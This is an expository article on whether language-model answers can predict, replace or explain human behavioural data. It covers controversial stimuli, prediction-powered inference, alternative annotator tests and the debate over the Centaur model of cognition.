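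Results also depend on how researchers choose the rewordings. A set written to make language models fail measures how badly they can fail, not how often they would fail on the items a psychologist would normally write. Both are worth knowing, but a paper should make clear which one it measured. Schröder and colleagues' results show that a high correlation on published scenarios doesn't automatically carry over to altered ones, but they don't establish how well a model would do on a random sample of new scenarios.

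Some changes, such as swapping the order of two equivalent options or replacing a name, should not affect people's answers. If the model's answer changes, it is sensitive to something that people ignore. A good test includes both these changes and changes that do affect people's answers. A model that always gave the same rating would pass on all of the first kind, and a model that reacted strongly to every edit might pass on many of the second.

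Studdiford and Lupyan's soup scenes are useful here because people often fail on the reworded version. To predict those participants well, a model has to fail in response to the same changes.

### Stimuli that make models disagree

Rewording shows where one model departs from people, but researchers often have several models that fit the existing data and want to know which is best. More data of the same kind may not help, because good models tend to make the same predictions about ordinary items. Controversial stimuli are items chosen because rival models predict different human answers to them.

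Suppose two language models predict which of two sentences people will find more natural. Before collecting any human data, the researcher runs both models on a large pool of sentence pairs to find pairs where model A predicts that people will choose the first sentence and model B predicts that they will choose the second. Each pair's score is the smaller of A's probability for the first sentence and B's probability for the second, so a pair scores high only when both models assign high probability to their predictions.

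| Pair | A's probability for the first sentence | B's probability for the first sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The researcher picks pair 4. In pair 3, model A predicts one choice with near certainty but B favours neither sentence, so the result could hardly count against B. The researcher also needs pairs where B favours the first sentence and A the second. Otherwise, a habit among participants of choosing whichever sentence came first would make A look better.

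Choosing pairs that separate the models well can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. If A's probabilities are exactly right, each response favours A over B, on average, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of A's predictions from B's. This is 0.007 nats for pair 1 and 1.40 for pair 4. The data become 20 times as probable under A as under B when the total reaches 3 nats, which takes about 430 responses to pair 1 but only two or three to pair 4.

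The model that wins such a comparison can still predict worse than chance. Suppose 70% of people choose the first sentence in pair 4, and model A's NLL is 0.76 while B's is 1.38. A wins, but a coin flip would score 0.69, which is better than both. Researchers still have to compare the winner's score with guessing and with the noise ceiling on the same items.

Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte introduced the method for neural networks in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). They created images rather than searching a pool for them, adjusting the pixels until two networks classified the same image as different handwritten digits or, in a second set of small pictures, different objects. People then judged how likely each digit or object was to be present. The networks that best predicted these judgements had learned what images of each kind look like as a whole. Those that had learned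 only to attach labels did worse, and no network fully explained people's responses.

Geirhos and colleagues designed images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. These also separate rival models, because a model that goes by shape has to give a different answer from one that goes by texture. Golan's method automates the search for such stimuli, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance how the models differ.

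Text is harder to adjust than an image, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (2023), Golan and colleagues therefore selected some sentences from existing text and built others by replacing words. They compared nine models, from simple word-sequence counts to transformers, on hundreds of sentence pairs about which two models disagreed. GPT-2 agreed with people most, but the pairs exposed serious faults in it. The models are now very old, but the procedure works on any two models that give a probability for each sentence. This excludes commercial models whose developers hide those probabilities.

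In a newer study of faces by Guo and colleagues (2026), six networks fell further short of the noise ceiling on controversial faces than on random ones. With random faces alone, the networks would have seemed about equally good and fairly close to people. The results on controversial faces supported training a network either to recover the settings a graphics program used to draw the face or to classify natural photographs.

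Scores on controversial items don't measure a model's usual accuracy. At least one of the two models must be badly wrong about each item, so average scores fall even if both models are good on ordinary items. Images built pixel by pixel can also look like nothing people normally see, and someone who thinks a model should only explain judgements of natural images could reasonably give them less weight. Selecting natural items from a large pool avoids this objection but usually produces weaker disagreements between the models.

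A model added later may perform best only because the researchers searched for items on which the original models would fail, and never searched for the new model's failures. To compare it fairly, they need to include it in a new search and test people on the new items.

Researchers can apply the same idea to data they already have. In the slot-machine example, they would separately score the five choices made after the losses began, because the two models differed most on those choices. For Centaur, they would score the trials on which the predictions of a model given only the earlier choices differ from those of a model given the full transcript. They have to select these trials from the models' predictions alone, because selecting trials on which people switched would favour whichever model predicts more switching.

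## When model answers can stand in for human data

If a language model matched people's choices in one pricing study, a company planning a similar study might ask the model instead of its customers. Hullman and colleagues call this approach validate-then-simulate. It relies on the similarity between the two studies to justify replacing people's answers with the model's.

Hullman and colleagues cite one group that found models showed human-like effects in trust games and concluded that models could help study human trust in general. Others propose using models to simulate elites, small minorities or people from the past, from whom data are hard or impossible to get.

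### What counts as a match

The study of 156 experiments mentioned earlier is *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments came from psychology and management, and all of them ask participants to respond to a written scenario. Li explains in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that the team chose these experiments because the scenarios are invented, so respondents don't need to have lived through them.

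Each model reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Where people had shown no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

Because the false alarm rate is so high, a significant result from a model is only weak evidence that the effect exists in people. Suppose a researcher tests 100 new hypotheses, of which 50 are true of people. If the model detects 80% of the real effects and falsely reports an effect for 76% of the untrue hypotheses, it will report 40 real effects and 38 false ones. A significant result is then right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for a hypothesis picked at random. If only 10 of the 100 hypotheses are true, a significant result is right about 10% of the time, again almost the same as picking at random. The models do better on the direction of effects,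 since an effect counted as reproduced only if it went the same way as in people.

Li's explanation is that human experiments are noisy because people's minds wander, while repeated runs of one model are like one respondent answering repeatedly, so even small differences between groups stand out. If so, some of the original studies may have missed real effects that appeared in the models' answers. But when answers vary this little, a small quirk of the model also becomes statistically significant. The effects were also two to three times as large in the models as in people.

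Large human replications can help to test whether models detect real effects that small human samples missed, because larger samples are less likely to miss them. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, compared models with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. In their pilot results, models with varied personas matched the project's results for 55.6% of the findings that had replicated in people and 14.3% of those that hadn't. These percentages fit 5 of 9 studies and 1 of 7, so they are very rough, but they don't support the idea that the models were detecting missed effects.

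### Similar for people, different for a model

The argument next assumes that study B is similar to study A. Hullman and colleagues report that the models' replication rate for main effects in the 156 experiments fell from 77% to 42% when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. According to Li, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. A match between model and human answers on a scenario about promotion at work is therefore poor evidence of a match on one about racial discrimination at work, even if both scenarios have the same format and rating scale.

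When researchers judge how similar a model is to people, they also tend to assume that abilities found together in people occur together in the model. Someone who can explain what a metaphor is can usually recognise one in a text, but a model may give a correct explanation and still fail to recognise one.

A can also be a poor guide to B if A's materials leaked into the model's training data but B's did not. Hullman and colleagues draw here on an econometric framework by Jens Ludwig and colleagues, which requires that the training data contain no scenario from the relevant population.

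In a narrow family of studies, researchers can estimate a model's error even if it has memorised some of the experiments. For example, a researcher can list every version of a bargaining game, varying the number of players and the money at stake, then test people on a random sample of the versions. The model's average error on the sample is a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list. The estimate doesn't apply to games outside the list.

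### Small errors that change the conclusion

Substitution can fail even when the model is nearly right about study B. Suppose 50% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would donate to a charity, and a model predicts 55% and 45%. The model is off by only 5 points for each party, and with equal numbers in each party, its overall average is exactly right. But a study that used the model's answers to compare the parties would show a 10-point gap that doesn't exist, and adding simulated participants would make the gap look more certain.

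More generally, let Z be the characteristic under study and ε the model's answer minus the person's. In a regression of the answers on Z alone, using the model's answers shifts the estimated effect of Z by

bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

For two groups, the bias is the difference between their average errors, here 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. An overall accuracy score doesn't show this bias. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimate based on them was off by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

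Hullman and colleagues conclude that substituting model answers for human data is unsuitable for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. A researcher would need human answers from study B to know that the model's errors there are unrelated to party, but substitution was supposed to make those answers unnecessary.

Behavioural scientists always generalise beyond their samples, for instance from students to adults in general, but they start from an estimate that is valid for the people they studied. A simulated study may not give a valid estimate for any group of people.

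### Correcting the model with some human answers

Researchers can instead collect human answers for some of the cases and use them to correct the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people would say yes across a large pool of cases, each pairing a respondent with a question. The model answers 2,000 cases drawn at random, and its average is 0.62. Both the model and people answer another 200 random cases, where the model averages 0.58 and people average 0.50. The model's error on the shared cases is 0.08, so

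corrected average = 0.62 − (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.54

The result is higher than the people's 0.50 because the model answered yes at a higher rate on the 2,000 cases than on the 200. This suggests that the 200 happened to include unusually few cases that get a yes, and the correction adjusts for that.

If f is the model's answer, Y the person's, n the number of shared cases and N the number that only the model answered, then

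variance of the corrected average = Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N

and the 95% confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With human answers alone, the variance is Var(Y)/n. The correction therefore helps when the model's errors vary much less than people's answers do. A constant error does no harm, because the subtraction removes it completely.

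The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that every answer is yes or no. The last column shows how many human answers would give the same precision without the model.

| Data used | Estimate and 95% interval | Equivalent human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human answers alone | 0.50 ± 0.069 | 200 |
| With a model that differs from people on 10% of cases | 0.54 ± 0.047 | 427 |
| With a model that differs on 20% | 0.54 ± 0.065 | 230 |
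| With a model that differs on 30% | 0.54 ± 0.078 | 158 |

Once the model and people disagree on more than about 23% of cases, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. Running the model on more cases hardly helps. With 20% disagreement, even an unlimited number of model answers would raise the equivalent sample size only from 230 to 258.

A later version of the method multiplies the model's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero when the model is uninformative. With the best weight and a very large number of model answers, n human answers are worth

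n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. A correlation of 0.71 doubles the effective sample, but 0.2, about the average for the digital twins tested by Peng and colleagues, adds only 4%.

The gains in behavioural research have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by David Broska, a member of their team, that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have given. Another group added model answers to 100 human responses in each of two social surveys and gained up to 14%. For a simple average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between model and human answers. Better models should raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency limits how high it can get.

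Hullman and colleagues write that a properly weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from human data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is guaranteed only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few human answers. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the method improves precision only when the correlation is above

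1 / √(n − 2)

The required correlation is 0.07 with 200 human answers and 0.24 with 20, so a model like the digital twins would make a 20-person study less precise. Using the same people to set the weight and estimate the average also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human sample in two, but that raises the required correlation with 20 answers to 0.35.

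The correction doesn't require an accurate model, but the shared cases and the larger set must come from the same population, or researchers must be able to reweight one to resemble the other. They must also not have trained the model on either set. Choosing the prompt that works best on the shared cases would cause a similar problem, because it makes the measured error too small. The method treats the human answers as the truth, so it can't remove errors from participants who used a chatbot.

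The human data used to correct a model's answers must come from the population being studied, which rules out many of the most ambitious uses. If the model's answers are 0.08 too high for Americans and 0.20 too high for Indians, a correction based on Americans leaves the Indian estimate 0.12 too high. For people from the past, there may be nobody to ask. Even where some human data exist, researchers have to decide whether adding model answers is worth the trouble. A 13% larger effective sample could matter in an expensive health study, but it would add little to a cheap online survey that already has enough participants.

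### Replacing a human rater

Developers often use a language model to rate the answers of other AI systems, and researchers use models to label texts. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman argues that correction should bring larger gains in these tasks than in simulated surveys, because people usually agree more about labels than about opinions. Researchers also want to know whether a model could replace one of their human raters, or annotators.

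Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as a left-out person does. They recommend having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the remaining people's labels. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if

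ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a statistical adjustment for making several comparisons.

Suppose the model matches the others better on 15 of 100 items, the left-out person does on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats this person (p = 0.006), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p = 0.20). A model can therefore pass despite being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The test is also most lenient when the model is compared with experts, whose labels are presumably the most valuable.

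Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results varied even within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with those involving shape, such as symmetry. These models are old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact pass rates.

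A model does best on this test by always giving the majority's label. That is suitable when a researcher needs one label per item, but it would erase the minority view in a study of disagreement. The result also depends on who the annotators are, since a model may pass because they were careless.

### Raters who disagree

Many datasets don't meet the original test's requirement that the same people label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and others, removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, then forms a mixed panel by replacing one of them with the model's label. It uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement in the human and mixed panels, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if it raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than 10% in at least about 95% of the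 resamples. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56.

Eighteen models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and every model tested passed on restaurant reviews. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.61.

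One image dataset also had correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people largely agree. When people hardly agree, the permitted loss is so large that a model answering at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

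A model can also pass by agreeing with most annotators while misrepresenting a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. For studies without group labels, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model if it makes the panel agree too much.

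Trying many models and prompts makes it easier to find a combination that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. The researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion, so some of the best ones may have passed by chance. Testing the best combination for each criterion again on new answers would show how many did.

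Passing either test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two AI systems. Suppose a model rates as well as a person overall but rates long answers too highly. If one chatbot writes longer answers than the other, the model's ratings will favour it. Hullman notes that the bias problem described above also applies to labels, so the comparison still needs to be corrected using human ratings of both chatbots.

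### Using the model before the human study

If researchers use a model's answers only to decide what to test on people, they don't have to rely on those answers as evidence. Hullman and colleagues call this simulate-then-validate. For example, a psychologist who thinks that mindfulness helps students study could design the exercise and measure studying in dozens of ways, few of which may show an effect. Small pilot studies with people give noisy evidence about which design is best, whereas a model can try all of them cheaply. The model can also help find confusing questions and errors in the survey before anyone takes it.

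Ranking designs by predicted effect is more promising than keeping those with significant results in the models' answers, because those answers often show effects that people's don't. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between the models' effect sizes and people's at roughly 0.5 for the 156 experiments, compared with 0.85 in the study by Hewitt and colleagues. If a researcher runs the top-ranked of ten designs and the effects follow a normal distribution, a perfect ranking would give an effect that averages 1.54 standard deviations above that of the average design. A ranking with a correlation of 0.5 would give half that gain, or 0.77 standard deviations.

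This is probably optimistic, because ten versions of one exercise differ less than 156 separate experiments do and are therefore harder to rank. Small effects are also harder to predict. In one set of simulated social interactions, such as bargaining over a mug, a model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 field experiments with about 78% accuracy but did worse on experiments about gender and those in non-Western settings. A ranking that mixes such topics with others could place good ideas too low.

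If a researcher drops a good design because the model ranked it low, the human study that follows can't reveal the mistake. Also testing a few low-ranked designs would show how often this happens. Hullman and colleagues also suggest that when laboratories report their final human results, they describe how they used models, so that others can learn how far to trust the rankings.

One suggestion is to use models to decide which published findings most need replicating. The pilot by Wong and Maier is discouraging, because the models agreed with the human replications least often on the findings that had failed to replicate.

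Models can also help in ways that don't depend on predicting people correctly. Hullman suggests asking a model to generate artificial datasets in which, say, a treatment helps a few people a lot and everyone else not at all. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can check whether the planned sample size and analysis would work for such data.

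## Whether agreement shows shared cognition

A psychologist can use a model to choose between ten study designs without caring how the model works. Learning from the model how people think requires the shared-process claim, that it reaches its responses as people do. The argument for this claim runs as follows:

1. The model's responses agree closely with people's, errors included.
2. Leaks and shortcuts do not explain the agreement.
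3. A shared process is the best explanation that remains.
4. So the model and people probably share a process.

Researchers can test the first two premises with noise ceilings, held-out data and altered prompts. The third is harder to test, and much of the dispute about Centaur concerns it. Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, don't quite assert the conclusion. They call it a foundation model of human cognition, but describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

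### Three meanings of "the same process"

In the weakest sense, a model and people share cognition if they compute the same input-output function, giving the same response to every input. Behavioural fit measures this directly, but only on the items tested. In a stronger sense, they share cognition if they use the same algorithm, going through the same steps. In the strongest sense, they share a mechanism, with the same kind of physical parts carrying out those steps. Vision scientist David Marr drew a similar distinction between levels in 1982.

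Geirhos and colleagues use two ways of sorting a list to show that different algorithms can compute the same function. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller numbers on its left and the larger ones on its right, then does the same within each side. Mergesort splits the list in half until only single numbers are left, then merges them back together in order. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, both return 1, 2, 5, 8, and they agree on every other list too. So agreement on every possible input would not show which algorithm produced the results.

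Evidence other than matching answers can distinguish between processes that produce the same answers. If a list of eight numbers is already in order, a simple version of quicksort that always picks the first number as its pivot makes 28 comparisons, while mergesort makes 12, so someone could tell them apart by timing them. Psychologists measure response times for the same reason.

Binz and colleagues did look at response times. By Hick's law, people take longer when a choice is more uncertain. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in people's response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out that this uncertainty comes from the same choice probabilities that Centaur learned to match. Any model that predicts choices well should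 therefore predict response times fairly well, whatever its algorithm. Centaur's own response time depends on the hardware, not on how hard people find the choice.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use two clocks with identical faces to separate function from mechanism. One is driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital clock teaches you nothing about the cogs. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function.

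Computer chips don't contain neurons, so the claim worth debating is usually that AI systems and people use the same algorithms. Whether they do depends on how finely one describes the steps. Guest and Martin note that modern processors start on some instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, so the hardware's steps differ from those in the code. Anyone who claims that an AI system and a person share a process should therefore specify which steps they mean.

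Language models can also produce similar output while differing internally. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used about 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had completed. In one, a man who hated bees feared encountering a "hive", "swarm", "bee" or "nest". They compared the share of people who gave each word with the probabilities from three small language models. The best correlation with people's answers was 0.45, for Pythia. Pythia and GPT-2 agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.92.

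A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues translated each layer's activity into a provisional prediction. The predictions changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 but developed gradually in Pythia. If the two models therefore use different algorithms, at most one of them can use the same one as people, and the correlation with people doesn't show which. But the same contrast could appear if the models take similar steps and encode them differently, because the translation applies each model's final decoding step to its earlier layers, and that step may suit one model's earlier layers better than the other's.

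### The logic of the inference

Guest and Martin argue that research comparing neural networks with brains and behaviour often relies on the hidden premise that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. The two clocks show that this premise is false. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But they cannot deduce from this and a good correlation that the model does what humans do. That would be affirming the consequent, like concluding from wet grass that it must have rained when someone may have left a sprinkler on.

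Critics also complain that researchers count agreement between a network and people as evidence of a shared process, but don't count disagreement as evidence against one. For example, tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond that the network needs different training or an extra component, and rarely conclude that it doesn't work as people do.

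The natural reply is that science seldom proceeds by deduction. Wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, but it makes rain more likely, and how much more depends on how often the grass is wet for other reasons. Guest and Martin themselves say they don't want to impose deductive rules on inductive problems, but they add that probabilistic arguments must also get the direction of the relation between model and data right. On this view, agreement is evidence of a shared process, and we need to ask how strong that evidence is.

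### How strong the evidence is

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of a shared process after agreement = odds before × P(agreement if shared) / P(agreement if not shared)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model reaches its judgements by the same process as people, and the model then matches people in a test. If a match was 90% likely with a shared process and 80% likely without one, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.125 and the chance becomes 22%. If a match was 90% likely with a shared process and 10% likely without one, the odds rise ninefold and the chance becomes 69%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. All the figures are invented.

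| Chance of a shared process before the test | After agreement, 0.9 against 0.8 | After agreement, 0.9 against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 32% |
| 20% | 22% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% |

Training on human responses creates the situation in the middle column. Centaur's developers trained it on people's choices, so it was likely to agree with people whether or not it had learned their algorithm. The right-hand column requires a risky prediction, one that the model was not trained to get right and would probably get wrong without a shared process. A risky test is also more informative when the model fails. If the chance of a shared process starts at 20%, failure lowers it to 3% in the risky test and to 11% in the other.

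The 160 experiments in Centaur's training collection are not independent tests of shared cognition, so the evidence from each can't simply be multiplied together. If they were independent, multiplying 1.125 by itself 160 times would make the odds more than 100 million times higher. But if a flexible network can learn people's choices in 100 experiments without sharing their process, it can probably do so in the next 60 as well. Those later successes would then be almost equally likely whether or not the network shares people's process, and would hardly change the odds.

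Bayes' rule also explains why psychologists readily assume that two people who make the same mistakes think alike. People have similar brains and upbringings, so they probably think alike even before anyone compares their answers. A language model and a person are much less likely to share a thought process to begin with.

A risky test of shared cognition is hard to find because an AI could match human judgements through many other processes. For example, a network could have learned from a vast amount of text which mistakes people make and when. Controversial stimuli can rule out particular rival models, but agreement between an AI and people on these stimuli is strong evidence of a shared process only if rivals that nobody has built yet would probably fail to match people too.

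### Missing tests and missing limits

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, acknowledge that Centaur outperforms existing cognitive models and consider its training data a valuable resource. They object that Centaur was not put through severe tests, so nobody knows whether it accounts for many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. A low average error doesn't show that it does. In the horizon task, for example, Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it generated its own choices, they didn't show the effect the task is designed to measure.

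Centaur's developers did run some riskier tests, such as giving it new tasks and letting it play the two-step task on its own. Severity is a matter of degree. In the terms of the example above, the ratio for these tests was probably higher than 1.125, but it's hard to argue that it was close to 9, because the model's training data included many similar tasks.

Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that it behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Memory is a clear example of a missing limit. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, people can hold about three or four items in working memory, whereas Centaur can look up anything in a transcript of up to about 32,000 tokens. Centaur can still predict that a person will forget an item, because it has learned when people tend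 to forget. But it makes this prediction with the correct answer still in its input, whereas the person has lost the information, so the matching responses come from different processes.

A model with superhuman memory could still weigh up two gambles by the same process as people, provided that memory has little to do with the choice. Researchers would then have to argue for a shared process one task at a time, which is a much weaker claim than having a single model of the mind. Absurd instructions make a fair test only if researchers also give them to people, who may respond strangely too.

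Their last objection is that successful prediction isn't explanation, so even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person, it would still be unclear what psychologists had learned. Centaur's developers have a partial answer in their experiment on product ratings, where they used Centaur's predictions to find and correct the faults in a simple rule. But what psychologists learned about people from this is in the corrected rule, which anyone can read and test, and which would be just as informative if Centaur worked nothing like a person.

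### The ascription fallacy and the two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues call the inference from human-level behaviour to human-like processing the "ascription fallacy". Researchers commit it when they use a psychological theory of how people produce a response to explain an AI system that gives the same response, although the system may produce it in another way.

To show that a model can fit human decisions well without any claim to model cognition, they tried to match Centaur on the two-step spaceship task. They used five general-purpose models with no special training on psychology experiments. Each could retrieve a file describing how the task pays out. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 300 human decisions, alongside the published scores for the other models.

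| Model | NLL |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |

All five came close to Centaur and beat the specialised model. The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but this doesn't show that they perform equally well. To run the test, Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate how much Centaur's scores vary.

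The researchers also acknowledge that the scores are not strictly comparable. Centaur's scores come directly from its probabilities. For the other models, the researchers asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers, using a setting meant to make a model give its most likely answer every time. With this setting, the answers vary only because the software isn't perfectly repeatable, so the counts may reveal little about the model's probabilities.

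The retrieved file is a bigger problem because it listed which choices would lead to treasure on each trial. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the NLL rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The good fit therefore depended on information that no participant could have had.

This partly supports their argument, because a model that looks up the answers is clearly not doing what people do, yet it predicted people's choices better than a standard theory of the task did. It is weaker evidence against Centaur, which had no file of answers and had to predict the choices from what the person had seen. The comparison shows that a model can score well without working the way people do, but it gives no reason to think that Centaur did so.

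Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur's design for four features that theories of human learning attribute to people doing this task: learning from each reward as it comes, working out which spaceship leads where, remembering the first choice until the reward arrives, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with remembering the first choice. They combined this result with scores for its range of abilities and its fit to behaviour, and gave it an overall plausibility of 0.42 out of 1. Changing how much each score counted gave values between 0.32 and 0.51.

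The list is more useful than the total because it identifies the steps a shared process would have to include. But the marks are based on how engineers build language models, not on an examination of Centaur's internal activity during the task. For example, Centaur got no credit for learning from rewards because its parameters stay fixed during a session. A network with fixed parameters can still change its predictions after every reward by using the rewards recorded in its prompt. Whether Centaur does this in the way the theory describes is an open question that an experiment on its internal activity could help answer.

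### Centaur's match with brain activity

Centaur's developers compared its internal activity with brain scans of people doing the two-step task, taken before each choice and after each reward. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity on the same trials, then tested it on trials they had left out. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues report that the correlation peaked at about 0.37.

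In a second analysis, the developers used brain scans of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences to check whether training on experiments had worsened the model's match with brain activity for ordinary language. Centaur predicted this activity slightly better than Llama across the pooled layers (p = 0.045), but not significantly better in any single layer.

This is better evidence than another set of matching choices, because the developers had not trained Centaur on brain scans, but it is still far from the ideal of 0.9 against 0.1. While someone does the two-step task, their brain registers what they chose and whether they found treasure. A regression can use information from any network that tracks the same events to predict brain activity, whatever steps the network goes through. Centaur's internal activity therefore supports a shared algorithm only if it predicts the scans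 better than a plain list of choices and rewards does.

Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that Centaur's lead over Llama shrinks in the later layers, where one might expect more abstract processing. They also tried to show that brain data is easy to match. They gave three language models one example of typical activity in 14 brain regions, then asked them to write down the activity at each decision. The models' patterns correlated with the real ones at 0.86 to 0.93.

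These figures are far higher than Centaur's 0.37, but they measure something much easier to predict. Some regions are always more active than others in this task, so a model that copied the example at every decision could get a high correlation across regions. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their result. The analysis of Centaur used a separate regression for each region, so a prediction that never changed would have been useless. The experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues is a good reason to be careful with correlations across regions, but it doesn't undermine Centaur's result, which was a different kind of measurement.

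### Models as scientific tools

Some cognitive scientists defend the use of AI models without relying on agreement alone. Frank and Goodman (2026), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, emphasise that current models are "stimulus-computable", meaning they can process stimuli similar to those people experience. Older cognitive models often needed a researcher to turn a photograph or sentence into a list of features first, so the researcher did part of the model's work.

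Frank and Goodman argue for training models on about as much data as a person gets and testing them with careful experimental probes. Both conditions make agreement more informative. A model trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes can reach human-like answers in ways a person can't, and limiting its training data rules out some of those ways. BabyLMs, described in the notes to an episode of the podcast Many Minds with Frank and Lupyan, are language models built on this principle, but Centaur is not, because it started from Llama 3.1. Two learners can still learn from the same data in different ways, so human-scale training reduces the number of rival explanations without eliminating them.

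We can also learn about people from a model that doesn't share their process. According to some theories, children could not learn certain rules of grammar from what they hear unless part of the rule were innate. If a BabyLM with no part of the rule built in learned it from the same amount of language, at least one learner would have learned the rule without that innate part. This would count against those theories even if children learned the rule in a different way.

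Yovel (2025), a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, goes further and describes AI as a computational model of the processes that psychology tries to explain, because it can generate human-like representations. The critics dispute how human-like those representations are, and at what level.

### When disagreement is misleading

Neither agreement nor disagreement between people and a model proves whether they share a process. Psychologists distinguish competence, meaning what someone's knowledge makes them capable of, from performance, meaning what they do in a particular test. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Firestone (2020) for the possibility that people have an ability that they show only in some situations, and Hu and Frank (2024) for the same possibility in language models.

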